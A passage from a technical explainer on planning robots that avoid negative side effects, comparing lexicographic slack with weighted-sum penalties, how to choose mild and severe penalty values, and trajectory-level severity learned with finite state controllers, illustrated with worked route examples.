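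The planning method comes from Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib (2015), in *Multi-Objective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences*. For one task and one penalty, it has three steps:

1. The agent solves the task alone. For every state s and action a, it calculates Q(s, a), the expected task cost of taking a now and then following the quickest plan.
2. In each state, it discards every action whose Q is more than a small amount η above the lowest one.
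3. It plans again to minimize the total penalty, using only the remaining actions.

If δ is the slack for the whole task, the set of remaining actions in state s is

A₂(s) = {a : Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a′) ≤ η}, with η = (1 − γ)δ,

where the minimum runs over all actions a′ and γ is the discount factor. The formula for η assumes the worst case, in which the agent loses the full η at every step forever. Discounting shrinks each later loss, so the total is

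η + γη + γ²η + … = η / (1 − γ) = δ.

The agent therefore never exceeds its slack, whatever the penalties are. With γ = 0.95, as in the 2022 experiments, η is one twentieth of δ.

### The smallest slack that avoids all damage

Users may not know how much slack to allow. Saisubramanian and colleagues give an algorithm that finds the minimum slack for avoiding side effects altogether:

1. Solve the task with all actions available and record the expected cost from the start.
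2. Disable every action that has a side effect.
3. Solve the task again. If there is still a way to complete it, return the difference between the two costs. Otherwise, return infinity.

In the earlier three-route example, route A costs 10 and does severe damage in one cell, B costs 12 and does mild damage in three, and C costs 18 and does none. Disabling the harmful actions leaves only C, so the algorithm returns 18 − 10 = 8. If C were closed, the algorithm would return infinity.

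The proof is by contradiction. If the agent needed more slack than the algorithm returns, the plan from the third step would cause a side effect, but that plan uses no harmful actions. If less slack were enough, there would be a better harmless plan than the one from the third step, but that step found an optimal harmless plan. The proof relies on solving both problems exactly and on knowing which actions are harmful.

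A deployed agent has only its learned penalty function. If the random forest misses the damage on route A, the algorithm returns a slack of 0. If it wrongly marks one cell on C as harmful, the algorithm returns infinity, although a harmless route exists. With regression, an average over many trees can be slightly above zero for a harmless move, so a designer would need to choose a threshold below which a predicted penalty counts as zero.

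The table continues the example with penalties of 0, 5 and 10. The last column adds task cost and penalty with equal weights.

| Route | Task cost | Penalty | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| B | 12 | 15 | 27 |
| C | 18 | 0 | 18 |

A lexicographic planner that picks one route takes A if the slack is below 8. A slack of 2 makes B available, but the planner still takes A because the total penalty for B's three mild cells is higher than the penalty for A's one severe cell. With a slack of 8, it takes C. Planning with the weighted sum also gives C.

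If the user considers 8 too much, or if the algorithm returns infinity, the user has to set the slack. The drawback of a generous slack is that the planner will use all of it for any improvement, however small. Saisubramanian and colleagues describe an agent with a slack of 50 percent of its task cost. With only 25 percent, its expected penalty would be 3, less than that of one mild side effect. The planner will use the other 25 percent to remove those 3 units, which many users would consider a bad trade.

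### When the limit for each state blocks the detour

The slack algorithm compares whole plans, but the planner checks one action at a time, so a detour that fits within the total slack can still fail the check.

Suppose routes A and C split at a fork, every move costs 1, and γ is 0.95. With discounting, route A's 10 moves cost about 8.03 and route C's 18 moves cost about 12.06. The algorithm returns the difference, 4.03, as the slack, which gives η = 0.20. Turning toward C at the fork loses all 4.03, which is more than η, so the planner discards that action and the robot takes A.

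The user can't fix this by allowing more slack. Even a robot that never arrives has a discounted cost of only 20, so the largest meaningful slack is about 12 and the largest limit is about 0.6. Many small detours don't help either. With 10 moves to go on a grid, a single step away from the goal adds two moves and raises the discounted cost by about 1.17. In this setting, the limit lets the planner choose only among equally quick routes.

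In the 2022 driving simulation, slowing down for a puddle adds 1 to the cost. Driving slowly all the way would add less than 20 after discounting, so the minimum slack is below 20 and η is below 1. A planner that applied this limit would never let the car slow down. But the agents caused less damage as their slack increased, so the simulation probably used a looser limit. Wray and colleagues describe their formula as a worst-case bound that can be relaxed in practice.

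However, relaxing the limit weakens the guarantee. If the agent may lose the full slack δ at every step, its total loss can reach 20δ. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that one earlier learning method with slack avoids such problems only by requiring very small slack, which makes its ordering effectively strict.

Miura, Wray and Zilberstein (2022), in *Heuristic Search for SSPs with Lexicographic Preferences over Multiple Costs*, confirm that limits for each state "overconstrain the available actions". They cite a 2015 result by Pineda, Wray and Zilberstein that the resulting plan can be arbitrarily worse than the best one. Their remedy is to apply the slack once, to the expected cost of the whole plan from the start:

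minimize the expected total penalty, subject to V(s₀) − V*(s₀) ≤ δ,

where V(s₀) is the plan's expected task cost from the starting state s₀ and V*(s₀) is the lowest possible one. This is a constrained Markov decision process, which standard linear programming can solve. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) also defines its tolerance in terms of whole policies. So does a later planner for side effects by Srivastava, Saisubramanian and colleagues, in *Planning and Learning for Non-markovian Negative Side Effects Using Finite State Controllers* (2023), which adds limits on how often each category of side effect may occur.

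When the slack applies to the whole plan, the best policy may choose actions at random. If the slack is 4 in the three-route example, the robot can take A and C with equal probability. Its expected task cost is 14 and its expected penalty is 5, half the penalty of always taking A. But the slack holds only on average. Half of the deliveries have a task cost of 18, and the other half still do severe damage. An owner may prefer a robot that always takes the same route, but finding the best policy without randomness is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves it efficiently in every case.

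Miura and colleagues compared the two kinds of slack in simulations of a search for survivors, a racing car and a hybrid vehicle. They set each state's limit equal to the total slack, a much looser rule than (1 − γ)δ. In the search, small changes to this limit caused sudden jumps in rescue time and fuel use, while changes to the total slack shifted the balance between them more gradually. In the races, both methods often reached similar values, but results with per-state limits fluctuated more as the slack changed. The theoretical problem is therefore severe under the strict formula but milder in practice when designers relax the formula.

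### Adding the penalty to the task cost

Anand and colleagues avoid slack by planning with one reward,

R(s, a) = θ₁ R_T(s, a) + θ₂ R̂_N(s, a),

where R_T is the task reward, R̂_N is the learned penalty function, and θ₁ and θ₂ are fixed weights. The designer can tune the weights, but all the published experiments set both to 1. Since each move costs 1, the robot will accept up to 10 extra moves to avoid one severe side effect and up to 5 to avoid a mild one.

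Only the ratio of the weights matters. If θ₁ is 1, route A in the example totals 10 + 10θ₂ and route C totals 18, so the robot takes C when θ₂ is above 0.8. Doubling θ₂ has the same effect as doubling both penalties, so the designer only has to decide how much task cost each kind of damage is worth.

Saisubramanian and colleagues give this as a reason to keep the two objectives separate. The task cost may be in minutes and the penalty in the price of cleaning a rug, and finding a weight that makes them comparable takes careful tuning. Slack needs no conversion because it has the same unit as the task cost. A user can say "no more than five extra minutes" without putting a price on the rug. Slack may also be easier to set than a fixed time limit. As Miura and colleagues note, a fixed limit may be impossible to meet, whereas there is always a plan within the slack if the task is possible.

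A weighted sum also can't select some plans, whatever the weight. Suppose route B costs 15 and does mild damage in only one cell. A lexicographic planner with a total slack of 5 selects B, since B's penalty is 5 and A's is 10. A weighted sum ranks B above A only if θ₂ is above 1, but ranks B above C only if θ₂ is below 0.6. Wray and colleagues prove more generally that weights can't reproduce every lexicographic policy, although their proof uses a problem where the order of the objectives differs between states.

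The weighted sum has a practical advantage because it gives the agent an ordinary planning problem with a single objective. But lexicographic planning need not take much longer. On road maps of ten American cities, it took between 1.1 and 4.4 times as long as planning with weights on the same kind of processor.

The weighted sum also avoids wasteful detours. If route A did only mild damage in one cell, its total would be 15 and the robot would take it, whereas a lexicographic planner with a slack of 8 would add 8 units of task cost to avoid a penalty of 5. But the weighted sum doesn't limit the total extra task cost, so if a short route does enough damage, the robot may accept a detour of any length.

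### What prediction errors do to each planner

The two methods also respond differently to errors in the learned penalty. The table shows which of the original three routes the robot takes, assuming the lexicographic planner has a total slack of 8 and breaks ties in favor of the lower task cost.

| Error in the learned penalty | Lexicographic planning | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|
| none | C | C |
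| all penalties half as large | C | A |
| severe cell on A predicted as mild | C | A |
| severe cell on A predicted as harmless | A | A |
| one harmless cell on C predicted as mild | C | A |
| one harmless cell on C predicted as severe | A | A |

Once the slack is set, the lexicographic planner chooses the available plan with the lowest penalty. Halving every penalty leaves the plans in the same order, so the route stays the same. The weighted sum adds penalties to task costs, so the size of the penalties matters too. When the forest underestimates the damage on A, the detour no longer has the lower total.

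The lexicographic planner is more sensitive to small false alarms than the weighted sum. If route A is harmless but the forest predicts a penalty of 0.1 for it, a robot with a slack of 8 will take C and waste 8 units. With a weighted sum, the robot will take A, because 10.1 is less than 18. Large false alarms are riskier for the weighted sum. If the forest predicts a total penalty of 30 for a harmless 10-unit route, the robot will prefer a 39-unit detour, which a slack of 8 would rule out.

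Only the 2022 experiments compare the two approaches directly. Saisubramanian and colleagues adapted the deviation penalty of Krakovna and colleagues into a weighted sum, tried weights between 0.1 and 0.9, and chose 0.8 as the best trade-off. The weighted agent did poorly at every query budget when it used a penalty model learned from exact penalties, although the lexicographic agent did well with the same kind of feedback. The weighted agent did much better with a perfect model of side effects, sometimes about as well as an agent that knew everything from the start.

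This is weak evidence that weighted sums are more vulnerable to learning errors. The box-pushing domain has only six combinations of features, so a forest trained on 7,000 exact answers should make few mistakes. The adapted method also compared each action with doing nothing, and the lexicographic agent did not, so the weights may not have caused the difference. And in the 2026 simulations, agents that used a weighted sum with learned penalties reduced damage substantially.

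### How much slack the experiments needed

Saisubramanian and colleagues also varied the slack from 40 to 100 percent of the value their algorithm returned. They used problems with avoidable side effects and allowed 7,000 queries for the agents that learned from people's answers and 100 episodes for those that explored. The average penalty tended to fall as the slack grew, while the task cost barely changed.

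In the three-route example, the same test would have shown no change until the slack reached 100 percent, because the only harmless route needs all of it. The gradual decline in the experiments suggests that the agents could avoid some damage with part of the slack, for example by slowing down at some puddles but not others.

The algorithm returns infinity when side effects are unavoidable. For those cases, the researchers set the slack at 15 percent of the task cost because avoidable side effects had typically needed no more. But the slack needed to avoid all damage on one set of maps is a poor guide to the slack needed to reduce damage on another. If route C is closed and B does mild damage in only one cell, the robot needs a slack of 2 to choose B over A. Fifteen percent of the task cost of 10 is 1.5, so the robot would take A and do the severe damage. In the 2026 navigation domain, even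 the agent that knew every side effect had a task cost 42 percent above the naive agent's, so a slack of 15 percent would have ruled out its plan.

It also doesn't settle what users would accept. In a survey about a robot vacuum cleaner and an autonomous car, Saisubramanian found that people were generally willing to tolerate a bounded loss, such as a longer route, especially from the car. That supports allowing some slack but doesn't show whether 15 percent is the right amount.

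### Harm that should come before the task

When the planner puts the task first, no penalty can override the slack. Suppose route B is closed and the severe side effect on A is an injury to a person, with a penalty of one million. A robot with a slack of 7 still takes A, because C is longer than the quickest route by 8. Better labels can't change this, since the planner discards C before it compares penalties. The weighted sum would select C here, but it would select A if the detour were long enough to outweigh the penalty for the injury.

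If no such trade is acceptable, the planner may need a lexicographic order with safety at the top. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) identifies a condition under which no single reward can represent a person's preferences and planning needs ordered objectives instead. Wray and colleagues also consider it natural to put plan safety before cost, but they warn that a strict order is too rigid when a minimal risk would save a great deal. They also let the order depend on the state. In their driving example, the planner puts travel time first when the driver is attentive and fatigue first when the driver is tired. A delivery robot could similarly put side effects first only when people are nearby.

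Reversing the order so that penalties come first creates a new problem, because a robot that stands still does no damage and incurs no penalty. Miura and colleagues prove that an optimal plan reaches the goal, but their proof assumes that never arriving has an infinite cost on the first objective. That assumption fails when penalties come first, so the designer would have to restrict the robot to plans that complete the task.

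A planner could also put avoiding severe side effects first, the task second and avoiding mild side effects third. In the original example, this would rule out A, and the robot would take B with a slack below 6 and C with a slack of 6 or more. The severity-label papers don't test this order, and it would depend heavily on the forest's predictions of severe damage. Without a limit on the task cost, a single false alarm could force a detour of any length.

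## Turning mild and severe into numbers

Both kinds of planner add up penalties along a route, but severity labels only rank side effects, with severe worse than mild and mild worse than none. An agent can't tell from the labels alone whether breaking a glass bowl is as bad as denting two cardboard boxes or two hundred, so somebody has to choose a number for each label.

### The numbers in the experiments

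Most of the experiments use penalties of 0, 5 and 10. Saisubramanian and colleagues use smaller values in their driving test with potholes. Driving fast through a shallow pothole gives the passenger a bumpy ride and has a penalty of 2. Driving fast through a deep one may also damage the car and has a penalty of 5. If a person rejects an action without stating its severity, the agent uses the largest penalty in the problem.

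Neither the 2022 article nor *Adaptive querying for reward learning from human feedback* gives a reason for these values or reports testing others. Saisubramanian and colleagues state only that the penalty is proportional to severity and depends on the user.

The values lead to trade-offs that few people would choose. With penalties of 5 and 10, two mild side effects are as bad as one severe one. In the pothole test, three bumpy rides add up to a penalty of 6, so a planner that minimizes penalties would risk damaging the car once to avoid shaking the passenger three times.

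Such consequences don't show up in some of the test domains. In the driving simulation with puddles, slowing down adds 1 to the task cost and prevents a penalty of 5 or 10. A planner that adds the two together would slow down as long as the mild penalty was above 1. The robot in the push domain can likewise prevent all damage by wrapping the box at a cost of 1. The exact numbers matter more in the navigation and vase domains, where the agent has to do some damage and can only choose which.

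The experiments also use the penalties to compare agents. In Anand and Saisubramanian's vase domain, choosing formats by reliability cut mild breakages from 6.8 to 0.8, while severe ones rose from 4.8 to 5.1. With penalties of 5 and 10, the average total fell from 82 to 55. But if one severe breakage counted for more than 20 mild ones, the agent that learned nothing would have the better score.

### Ratio and overall size

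Choosing penalties involves two decisions. The ratio of the severe penalty to the mild one determines how many mild side effects are as bad as one severe side effect. The overall size of the penalties determines how much task performance the agent should give up to avoid side effects. Halving every penalty leaves the ratio unchanged.

In the three-route example, route A has a task cost of 10 and one severe side effect, B has a task cost of 12 and three mild side effects, and C has a task cost of 18 and no side effects. The table shows the effect of changing the penalties. The middle columns add task cost and penalty with equal weights, and the last column assumes the slack applies to the whole route.

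| Penalties for none, mild, severe | Sum for A | Sum for B | Sum for C | Weighted sum chooses | Lexicographic planner with slack 2 chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 5, 10 | 20 | 27 | 18 | C | A |
| 0, 2.5, 5 | 15 | 19.5 | 18 | A | A |
| 0, 1, 10 | 20 | 15 | 18 | B | B |

The weighted sum selects a different route under each of the three scales, although all three put the severity labels in the same order. The lexicographic planner keeps route A when the penalties are halved, because A's penalty is still lower than B's. It switches to B when the ratio changes, because B's three mild side effects now total 3, while A's one severe side effect has a penalty of 10.

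The general rule is that a lexicographic planner with a fixed slack depends only on the ratio, while a weighted sum depends on both the ratio and the overall size. Let *m* be the penalty for a mild side effect and *s* the penalty for a severe one. The three sums are

A: 10 + s,  B: 12 + 3m,  C: 18.

The weighted sum selects C if *m* is above 2 and *s* is above 8. It selects B if *m* is below 2 and *s* is above 2 + 3m, which is possible only if the ratio is greater than 4. With the usual ratio of 2, the robot never takes B, whatever the overall size of the numbers. With a ratio of 10, it takes A if *m* is below about 0.29, B if *m* is between 0.29 and 2, and C if *m* is higher. The lexicographic planner with a slack of 2 takes B whenever the ratio is above 3. The numbers make no difference if the slack is below 2, because the planner can only choose A, or if it is at least 8, because the planner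 can take C, which does no damage.

The same problem arises with rewards. Weng (2011), in *Markov Decision Processes with Ordinal Rewards*, studies planning when people know the order of the rewards but not their values. In one example, an agent can collect a small reward at every step, or try for a big reward and risk losing a turn each time. If the rewards are 1 and 2, collecting the small one is worth 2 and trying for the big one is worth 3.2. If they are 9 and 10, the small one is better, because collecting it is worth 18 and trying for the big one is worth 16. Trying for the big reward is better only when it is more than 1.25 times the small one.

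Weng also proves that the number doesn't matter if there is only one value besides zero. After strict approval, every harmful action has the same penalty, so a lexicographic planner will behave the same whether that penalty is 5 or 5,000. A planner that uses a weighted sum will not, because it weighs the penalty against task costs.

A follow-up paper, *Ordinal Decision Models for Markov Decision Processes* (Weng, 2012), shows that multiplying all rewards by the same positive number never changes which policy is best. A designer who uses a lexicographic planner can therefore set the severe penalty to 1 and then only has to choose the mild penalty, between 0 and 1. For a weighted sum, the designer has to choose two numbers, both in units of task cost.

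But the penalty for harmless actions has to stay at zero. Adding a constant to every reward is safe in many planning problems, but Weng notes an exception for problems that end in a state where the agent stops acting, as a delivery does. If the penalties were 1, 6 and 11, and each unit of task cost were one move, the extra 1 per move would add more to the totals of longer routes. The sums would be 30 for A, 39 for B and 36 for C, so the robot would take A instead of C and do the severe damage.

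The ratio also affects how much harm the rule for unknown severity does. If people only reject actions, the robot will treat all three mild cells on route B as severe, which raises B's sum to 42. With true penalties of 5 and 10, this doesn't change the robot's choice, because C is the best route anyway. With true penalties of 1 and 10, the robot will take C, whose sum is 18, instead of B, whose true sum is 15.

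### Prices and tolerance

Some damage has a price. Suppose it costs 30 dollars to clean a rug and 90 dollars to replace a glass bowl. The penalty for breaking the bowl is then three times the penalty for dirtying the rug. To set the penalties in minutes, the owner has to decide what the robot's time is worth. At 3 dollars per minute, the penalties would be 10 minutes for the rug and 30 for the bowl.

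When people change the environment instead of retraining the agent, Saisubramanian and colleagues assume a common unit like this for the penalty and the cost of the change. In the pothole test, filling a pothole has a cost of 2, so filling a shallow one that the car would hit once gains nothing, while filling a deep one gains 3. Halving the penalties would make filling the shallow pothole a net loss. The overall size of the penalties therefore matters here, although the car itself plans only for its task and doesn't use them.

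Prices are a poor guide to damage that money can't undo. A family heirloom may have a low market value, and the price of a new bowl doesn't include the trouble of sweeping up broken glass. The 2022 article's mathematical definition of a penalty allows for this with a parameter θ for the user's tolerance, but Saisubramanian and colleagues don't specify how θ changes the penalties. If lower tolerance doubled every penalty, a lexicographic planner would behave as before, and only more slack would make it more careful. To have an effect by itself, θ would have to change the ratio of severe to mild penalties.

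### Asking about trade-offs

People often find it easier to accept or refuse a particular trade than to name a number, and each such judgment sets an upper or lower limit on the penalty for side effects. Krakovna and colleagues describe two examples. An agent should walk around a vase rather than break it to save a few steps, so the penalty has to outweigh a small gain. An agent that makes an omelette has to break eggs, so the penalty must not outweigh the value of the task.

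In the three-route example, the robot can choose a route by asking the owner two questions, neither of which requires an exact penalty. It could first ask whether the owner would wait 8 more minutes to prevent one severe side effect. If so, *s* is above 8 and the robot can rule out route A. It could then ask whether the owner would wait 6 more minutes to prevent three mild side effects. If so, the robot should take C, and otherwise B. If the owner answers no to the first question, the robot can rule out C and has to ask about A and B instead.

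Regan and Boutilier (2009), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, describe a method that asks for only as much precision about rewards as the agent needs to find an optimal or nearly optimal policy. To decide when it knows enough, the agent considers its maximum regret, which is the most a policy could fall short of the best one under the true rewards.

Suppose the owner's answers so far show that *m* is between 1 and 4 and *s* is between 5 and 20. The table gives the worst case for each route.

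| Route | Worst case for this route | Its sum | Best alternative | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | s = 20, m = 1 | 30 | B, with 15 | 15 |
| B | m = 4, s = 5 | 24 | A, with 15 | 9 |
| C | s = 5 or m = 1 | 18 | A or B, with 15 | 3 |

If a loss of 3 is acceptable, the robot can take C and stop asking, although it still doesn't know either penalty.

A robot on a real map has far more than three plans, and finding the one with the lowest maximum regret can take a lot of computing, which is why Weng objects to the method. Regan and Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Additive Reward Functions for Markov Decision Processes*, reduce the work when the total reward is a sum of separate parts. They tested this on problems from computer management and assistive technology. Penalties for side effects have an even simpler structure, since the only unknowns are *m* and *s*. The severity-label papers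 don't ask people about trade-offs, but their agents already have a budget for questions, and a few more would use little of it.

### Fitting numbers to ratings

A designer could also collect graded ratings and fit a reward model to them, a function that predicts how good people will find some behavior. Researchers have recently developed several ways to do this. How much the designer can learn about *m* and *s* from the ratings depends on what people rate.

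Severity labels are ratings of single actions. A standard model for ordered ratings assumes that each action has a hidden severity score *x* and that two thresholds, t₁ and t₂, separate the three labels:

P(none) = σ(t₁ − x), P(none or mild) = σ(t₂ − x), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

*Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) applies this model to people's comparisons of answers from language models, with grades such as "slightly better" and "significantly better". Developers had previously turned these grades into numbers by hand, for example 3, 2, 1 and 0, with no more justification than there is for the penalties of 0, 5 and 10. The paper's method learns the thresholds from the data instead, and on several benchmarks it did as well as or better than the hand-set numbers.

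But this method can't determine how large the penalties should be. Afsharrad and colleagues prove that if the model can place every training example in the right category, the best-fitting scores and thresholds grow without limit. Suppose an action labeled "mild" has a score of 2 and the thresholds are 1 and 3. The model gives "mild" a probability of 0.46. Multiplying all three numbers by ten raises the probability above 0.999, so the fit improves although nothing about the action has changed. Afsharrad and colleagues prevent this with regularization, an extra term that discourages large values, but the scale of the scores then depends partly on how strong the designer makes that term. Conflicting labels can also keep the scores finite, but the scale then reflects how consistent people's labels are, not how many minutes of delay they would accept.

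Ratings of whole routes narrow the penalties further, because each route's sum combines several side effects with the task cost. If a person rates route A "bad", B "okay" and C "good", B's sum must be above 18 and A's must be above B's. So *m* must be above 2 and *s* must be above 2 + 3*m*. This rules out *m* = 5 with *s* = 10, but allows *m* = 5 with *s* = 20, or *m* = 3 with *s* = 100.

Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, present a method that learns from such ratings. It repeatedly picks one recording from each rating class, ranks them by predicted total reward and adjusts the reward model until the ranks match the ratings. They prove that if the ratings contain no errors and the model can represent the person's true reward function, the method's solutions are exactly the reward functions that keep the rated recordings in order.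 Narrowing the choice further would take additional assumptions. In the example, 5 and 20 would fit the ratings as well as 3 and 100.

Kharyal and colleagues also had eight people rate short recordings of simulated robots, with 100 ratings per task, and let each person choose how many rating classes to use. The participants used between 4 and 12 classes, and some used a class only once. They reported a low workload, 2.05 on a scale from 1 to 7. Agents trained on these ratings learned faster than agents trained with an older rating method. The participants' choices suggest that people may prefer more than three severity labels, although they were rating how well a robot moved, not how much damage it did.

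The older method depends on how often people use each rating. *Performance Optimization of Ratings-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that the method sets the limits of each class so that the number of predicted rewards within them matches the number of recordings people put in that class. If a clumsy robot and a careful one broke the same kinds of things at different rates, the same person's ratings would lead to different limits for the two robots. This is a strange way to measure harm, because how bad it is to break a bowl doesn't depend on how many the robot has already broken.

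Wu, White and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Task Reward Learning from Human Ratings*, keep these limits but also convert the ratings directly into rewards with the formula

R = log(1 + α · total rating),

where they set α to 0.5. If a designer used this formula for penalties, with a total of 1 for a mild side effect and 2 for a severe one, the ratio would be about 1.7. With α at 5, it would be about 1.3. Wu and colleagues chose the logarithm because it keeps training stable, which is no reason to think that it matches what people care about. They tested the method only with ratings from a program, where it generally did better than the older method. Such a test can show that the agent learns well from a given scale, but not that the scale is right.

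An agent may not need numerical costs if it only has to separate acceptable from unacceptable behavior and never has to choose between two kinds of damage. When Haroon and Fleming replaced their yes-or-no labels with numerical costs, the average cost in a running task with a cost limit of 20 rose from 6.6 to 31. They explain that yes-or-no labels work well because a few simple features distinguish safe states from unsafe ones in these tasks, and each label covers about a thousand states.

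### Planning with the order alone

Sometimes the order of the labels is enough to decide between two plans. If a plan has M mild and S severe side effects, its penalty is

mM + sS = m(M + S) + (s − m)S.

Since *s* is at least as large as *m*, a plan with no more side effects in total and no more severe ones can't have a higher penalty, whatever the numbers are. If route B had only one mild side effect, it would have a lower penalty than A on every scale. The original route B has fewer severe side effects than A but more in total, so the order of *m* and *s* alone doesn't determine which route has the lower penalty. Weng points out that this test leaves many plans unranked. A robot could still use it to recognize when it needs to ask for numbers. More generally, *From Preference-Based to Multiobjective* (2017) describes planning with unknown reward values as a problem with several objectives,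 so planners for such problems can help.

A planner can rank every pair of plans by minimizing severe side effects first and mild ones second, within the slack for the task. The robot takes B with a slack of 2 and C with a slack of 8. The designer doesn't have to choose either penalty.

The drawback is that no number of mild side effects can outweigh a severe one. The robot would dent a hundred cardboard boxes to save one glass bowl. Weng makes the same objection to lexicographic orders among rewards, where one reward of the highest grade beats a hundred of the next. The problem is worse when outcomes are uncertain. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* explains that even a tiny improvement in the first objective takes priority over a large one in the second. A robot that could lower its chance of hitting the bowl from two in a million to one in a million would dent all hundred boxes to do so. A designer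 could instead limit how often each category may occur, but would then have to choose the limits.

A large ratio can have the same effect as a strict order. If every move succeeds and no plan causes more than 20 mild side effects, a ratio of 21 always gives priority to avoiding severe ones. If moves can fail, the expected numbers of severe side effects may differ between plans by tiny fractions, so the ratio may have to be much larger.

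Counting all side effects equally is simpler still. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) describes an agent by Neufeld that estimates the expected reward and the expected number of broken norms for each action. It chooses the action with the highest expected reward from those with the fewest expected violations. In the three-route example, it would take C. If C were closed, it would take A, because one severe violation is fewer than three mild ones. Counting equally still means choosing numbers, because it sets the ratio of severe to mild at 1. Keeping a separate count for each severity would avoid choosing a ratio.

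Weng proposes to derive the numbers from a familiar plan, called a reference point. One of the examples is close to severity labels: a robot crosses dangerous ground whose zones are safe, mildly dangerous, dangerous or very dangerous. The user picks an acceptable path as the reference, and the robot looks for a plan that does better than this path as often as possible. More exactly, it imagines drawing one step at random from its own plan and one from the reference, and maximizes the probability that its own step is the safer one. For three severity labels, this is equivalent to planning with the penalties

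m = M_ref,  s = M_ref + S_ref,

where M_ref and S_ref are the numbers of mild and severe side effects in the reference. Penalties of 5 and 10 correspond to a reference with five of each. Weng makes the same point in general: evenly spaced values imply a reference in which every grade is equally common. Penalties of 1 and 10 correspond to one mild side effect and nine severe ones.

This method can lead the robot to do severe damage that a careful user wants to avoid. If the user picks route B as the reference, with three mild side effects and no severe ones, both penalties are 3. Route A, with one severe side effect, then totals 3 and B totals 9, so a robot with a slack of 2 takes A. If the user picks A as the reference, the penalties are 0 for mild and 1 for severe, and the robot takes B. An acceptable path often contains no severe side effects, and then the formula penalizes severe damage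 no more than mild damage. Weng acknowledges that the method replaces the difficulty of choosing numbers with that of choosing a reference point.

As an alternative, Weng suggests comparing plans by a quantile. The planner orders each plan's steps from worst to best and looks at the grade a fixed fraction of the way along. Suppose each unit of task cost is one step. At 5 percent, the grade is "severe" for route A, "mild" for B and "none" for C, so B is better than A. At 20 percent, A's grade is "none" because only one of its ten steps does damage, while B's is still "mild", so A is better than B. At 50 percent, all three routes get "none". Weng considers it an advantage that quantiles don't depend on extreme values, but when a robot rarely breaks anything, the steps where it breaks a bowl are the extreme values.

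## Severity that depends on a whole trajectory or on several agents

Numbers such as 5 for mild and 10 for severe stand for the harm done by one action in one state. Some harm depends on what the agent did earlier or on what other agents are doing at the same moment, and in those cases a single state-action pair has no fixed severity.

### Harm that builds up

Suppose a passenger doesn't mind if the car drives fast through one or two puddles on a trip, but considers three or more a mild side effect with a penalty of 5. Per-puddle penalties can't express this. Penalties can't be negative, so for trips with one or two puddles to total zero, every puddle must have a penalty of zero, and a trip with three puddles also totals zero. If the designer instead spreads the 5 over three puddles, each has a penalty of about 1.67. With a weighted sum, the car would slow down even for a single puddle, because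 slowing down adds only 1 to the task cost.

As with a missing surface type, more labels don't help, because the car's state doesn't record how many puddles it has driven through. A designer could add a counter to the state, but Srivastava and colleagues point out that a larger state can make planning for the task intractable. Designers also often learn about side effects only after deployment, so they may not know what to count.

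### A small memory beside the model

Srivastava and colleagues instead use labels for complete trajectories. A person or a log from an earlier deployment supplies whole trips, each with one severity label, usually that of its worst side effect. The agent learns a finite state controller from these trips. The controller is a small machine that moves among a fixed number of nodes during a trip, so its current node summarizes the past. For the puddle rule, four nodes could stand for zero, one, two, and three or more puddles, and a fifth for the end of the trip.

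The designer supplies a function that translates each step into a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the car is going fast and whether there is a puddle with pedestrians nearby. If the controller is in node u and receives the facts o, it moves to node u′ with probability q(u′ | u, o). When the trip ends, the controller predicts the severity as "none", "mild" or "severe". The designer still has to guess which facts matter, as with the features of a random forest.

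The planner then works on pairs of a state and a node:

P(u′, s′ | u, s, a) = T(s, a, s′) · q(u′ | u, o).

The same street corner now counts as a different situation depending on how many puddles the car has already crossed, so the car can drive fast through two and slow down for the third. With seven nodes, the 1,800 states of the driving domain become at most 12,600 pairs of a state and a node. The original model of the task doesn't change.

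### Learning from the final label

The training data show what happened at each step and how the whole trip turned out, but not which node the controller was in along the way. If the agent knew the nodes, it could estimate the probabilities by counting. If it knew the probabilities, it could work out the likely nodes. Expectation-maximization, a standard algorithm for data with missing parts, alternates between the two:

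1. Start with random probabilities.
2. For each trip, use them to calculate how likely the controller was to be in each node at each step. The calculation runs forward from the start of the trip and backward from its label.
3. Treat the results as fractional counts and estimate the probabilities again. If the controller was in node 1 an expected 40 times when the car hit a puddle fast, and moved to node 2 an expected 30 of those times, the new probability of that move is 0.75.
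4. Repeat the last two steps until the fit barely improves.

The Dawid-Skene algorithm for finding blind spots works in the same way. No round makes the fit worse, but the result can depend on the random start. In *Mitigating Negative Side Effects*, a thesis on the same method, Srivastava (2023) therefore runs the algorithm ten times and keeps the controller with the highest accuracy on the test set. The reported accuracies are probably a little too high, because the test trips were also used to select the controller.

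Srivastava and colleagues tested the method on 15-by-15 grids in two domains. In box-pushing, the side effect is mild if the robot dirties up to a quarter of the rug and severe if it dirties more. In driving, it is mild if the car drives fast through puddles for more than a quarter of its route, but severe if the car drives fast through even one puddle near a pedestrian.

The agent learned from 75 labelled trips in box-pushing and 300 in driving, and the researchers tested its predictions on another 305 box-pushing trips and 1,155 driving trips. It needed far fewer labels than the 7,000 in the 2022 experiments, although a person would have to watch a whole trip to give each one. With four nodes, the controller predicted the right category 67 percent of the time in both domains. With eight, it reached 91 percent in box-pushing and 93 percent in driving, and a ninth node didn't help. Some errors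 are unavoidable in driving because no finite number of nodes can track a share of the route exactly when trips can be any length.

### A limit for each severity

The planner doesn't convert the categories into penalties. It looks for the plan with the lowest task cost that stays within the slack for the whole plan and also satisfies

Σ γᵗ Pr(Eₜ = c) ≤ α(c) for each harmful category c.

Here, Pr(Eₜ = c) is the probability that the trip ends at step t with a side effect of category c, and α(c) is the user's limit for that category.

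Take the three routes from before and ignore discounting. A costs 10 and is severe, B costs 12 and is mild, and C costs 18 and does no damage. Suppose the user allows severe damage on 10 percent of trips and mild damage on 20 percent. The best plan takes A 10 percent of the time, B 20 percent and C 70 percent, at an expected task cost of

0.1 × 10 + 0.2 × 12 + 0.7 × 18 = 16.

This is 6 more than the cost of A. With a slack of 5, no plan meets all the constraints, and with a slack of 6 or more, the robot always uses this plan. Unlike in lexicographic planning, slack here determines only whether the planner finds a plan, not which one it finds.

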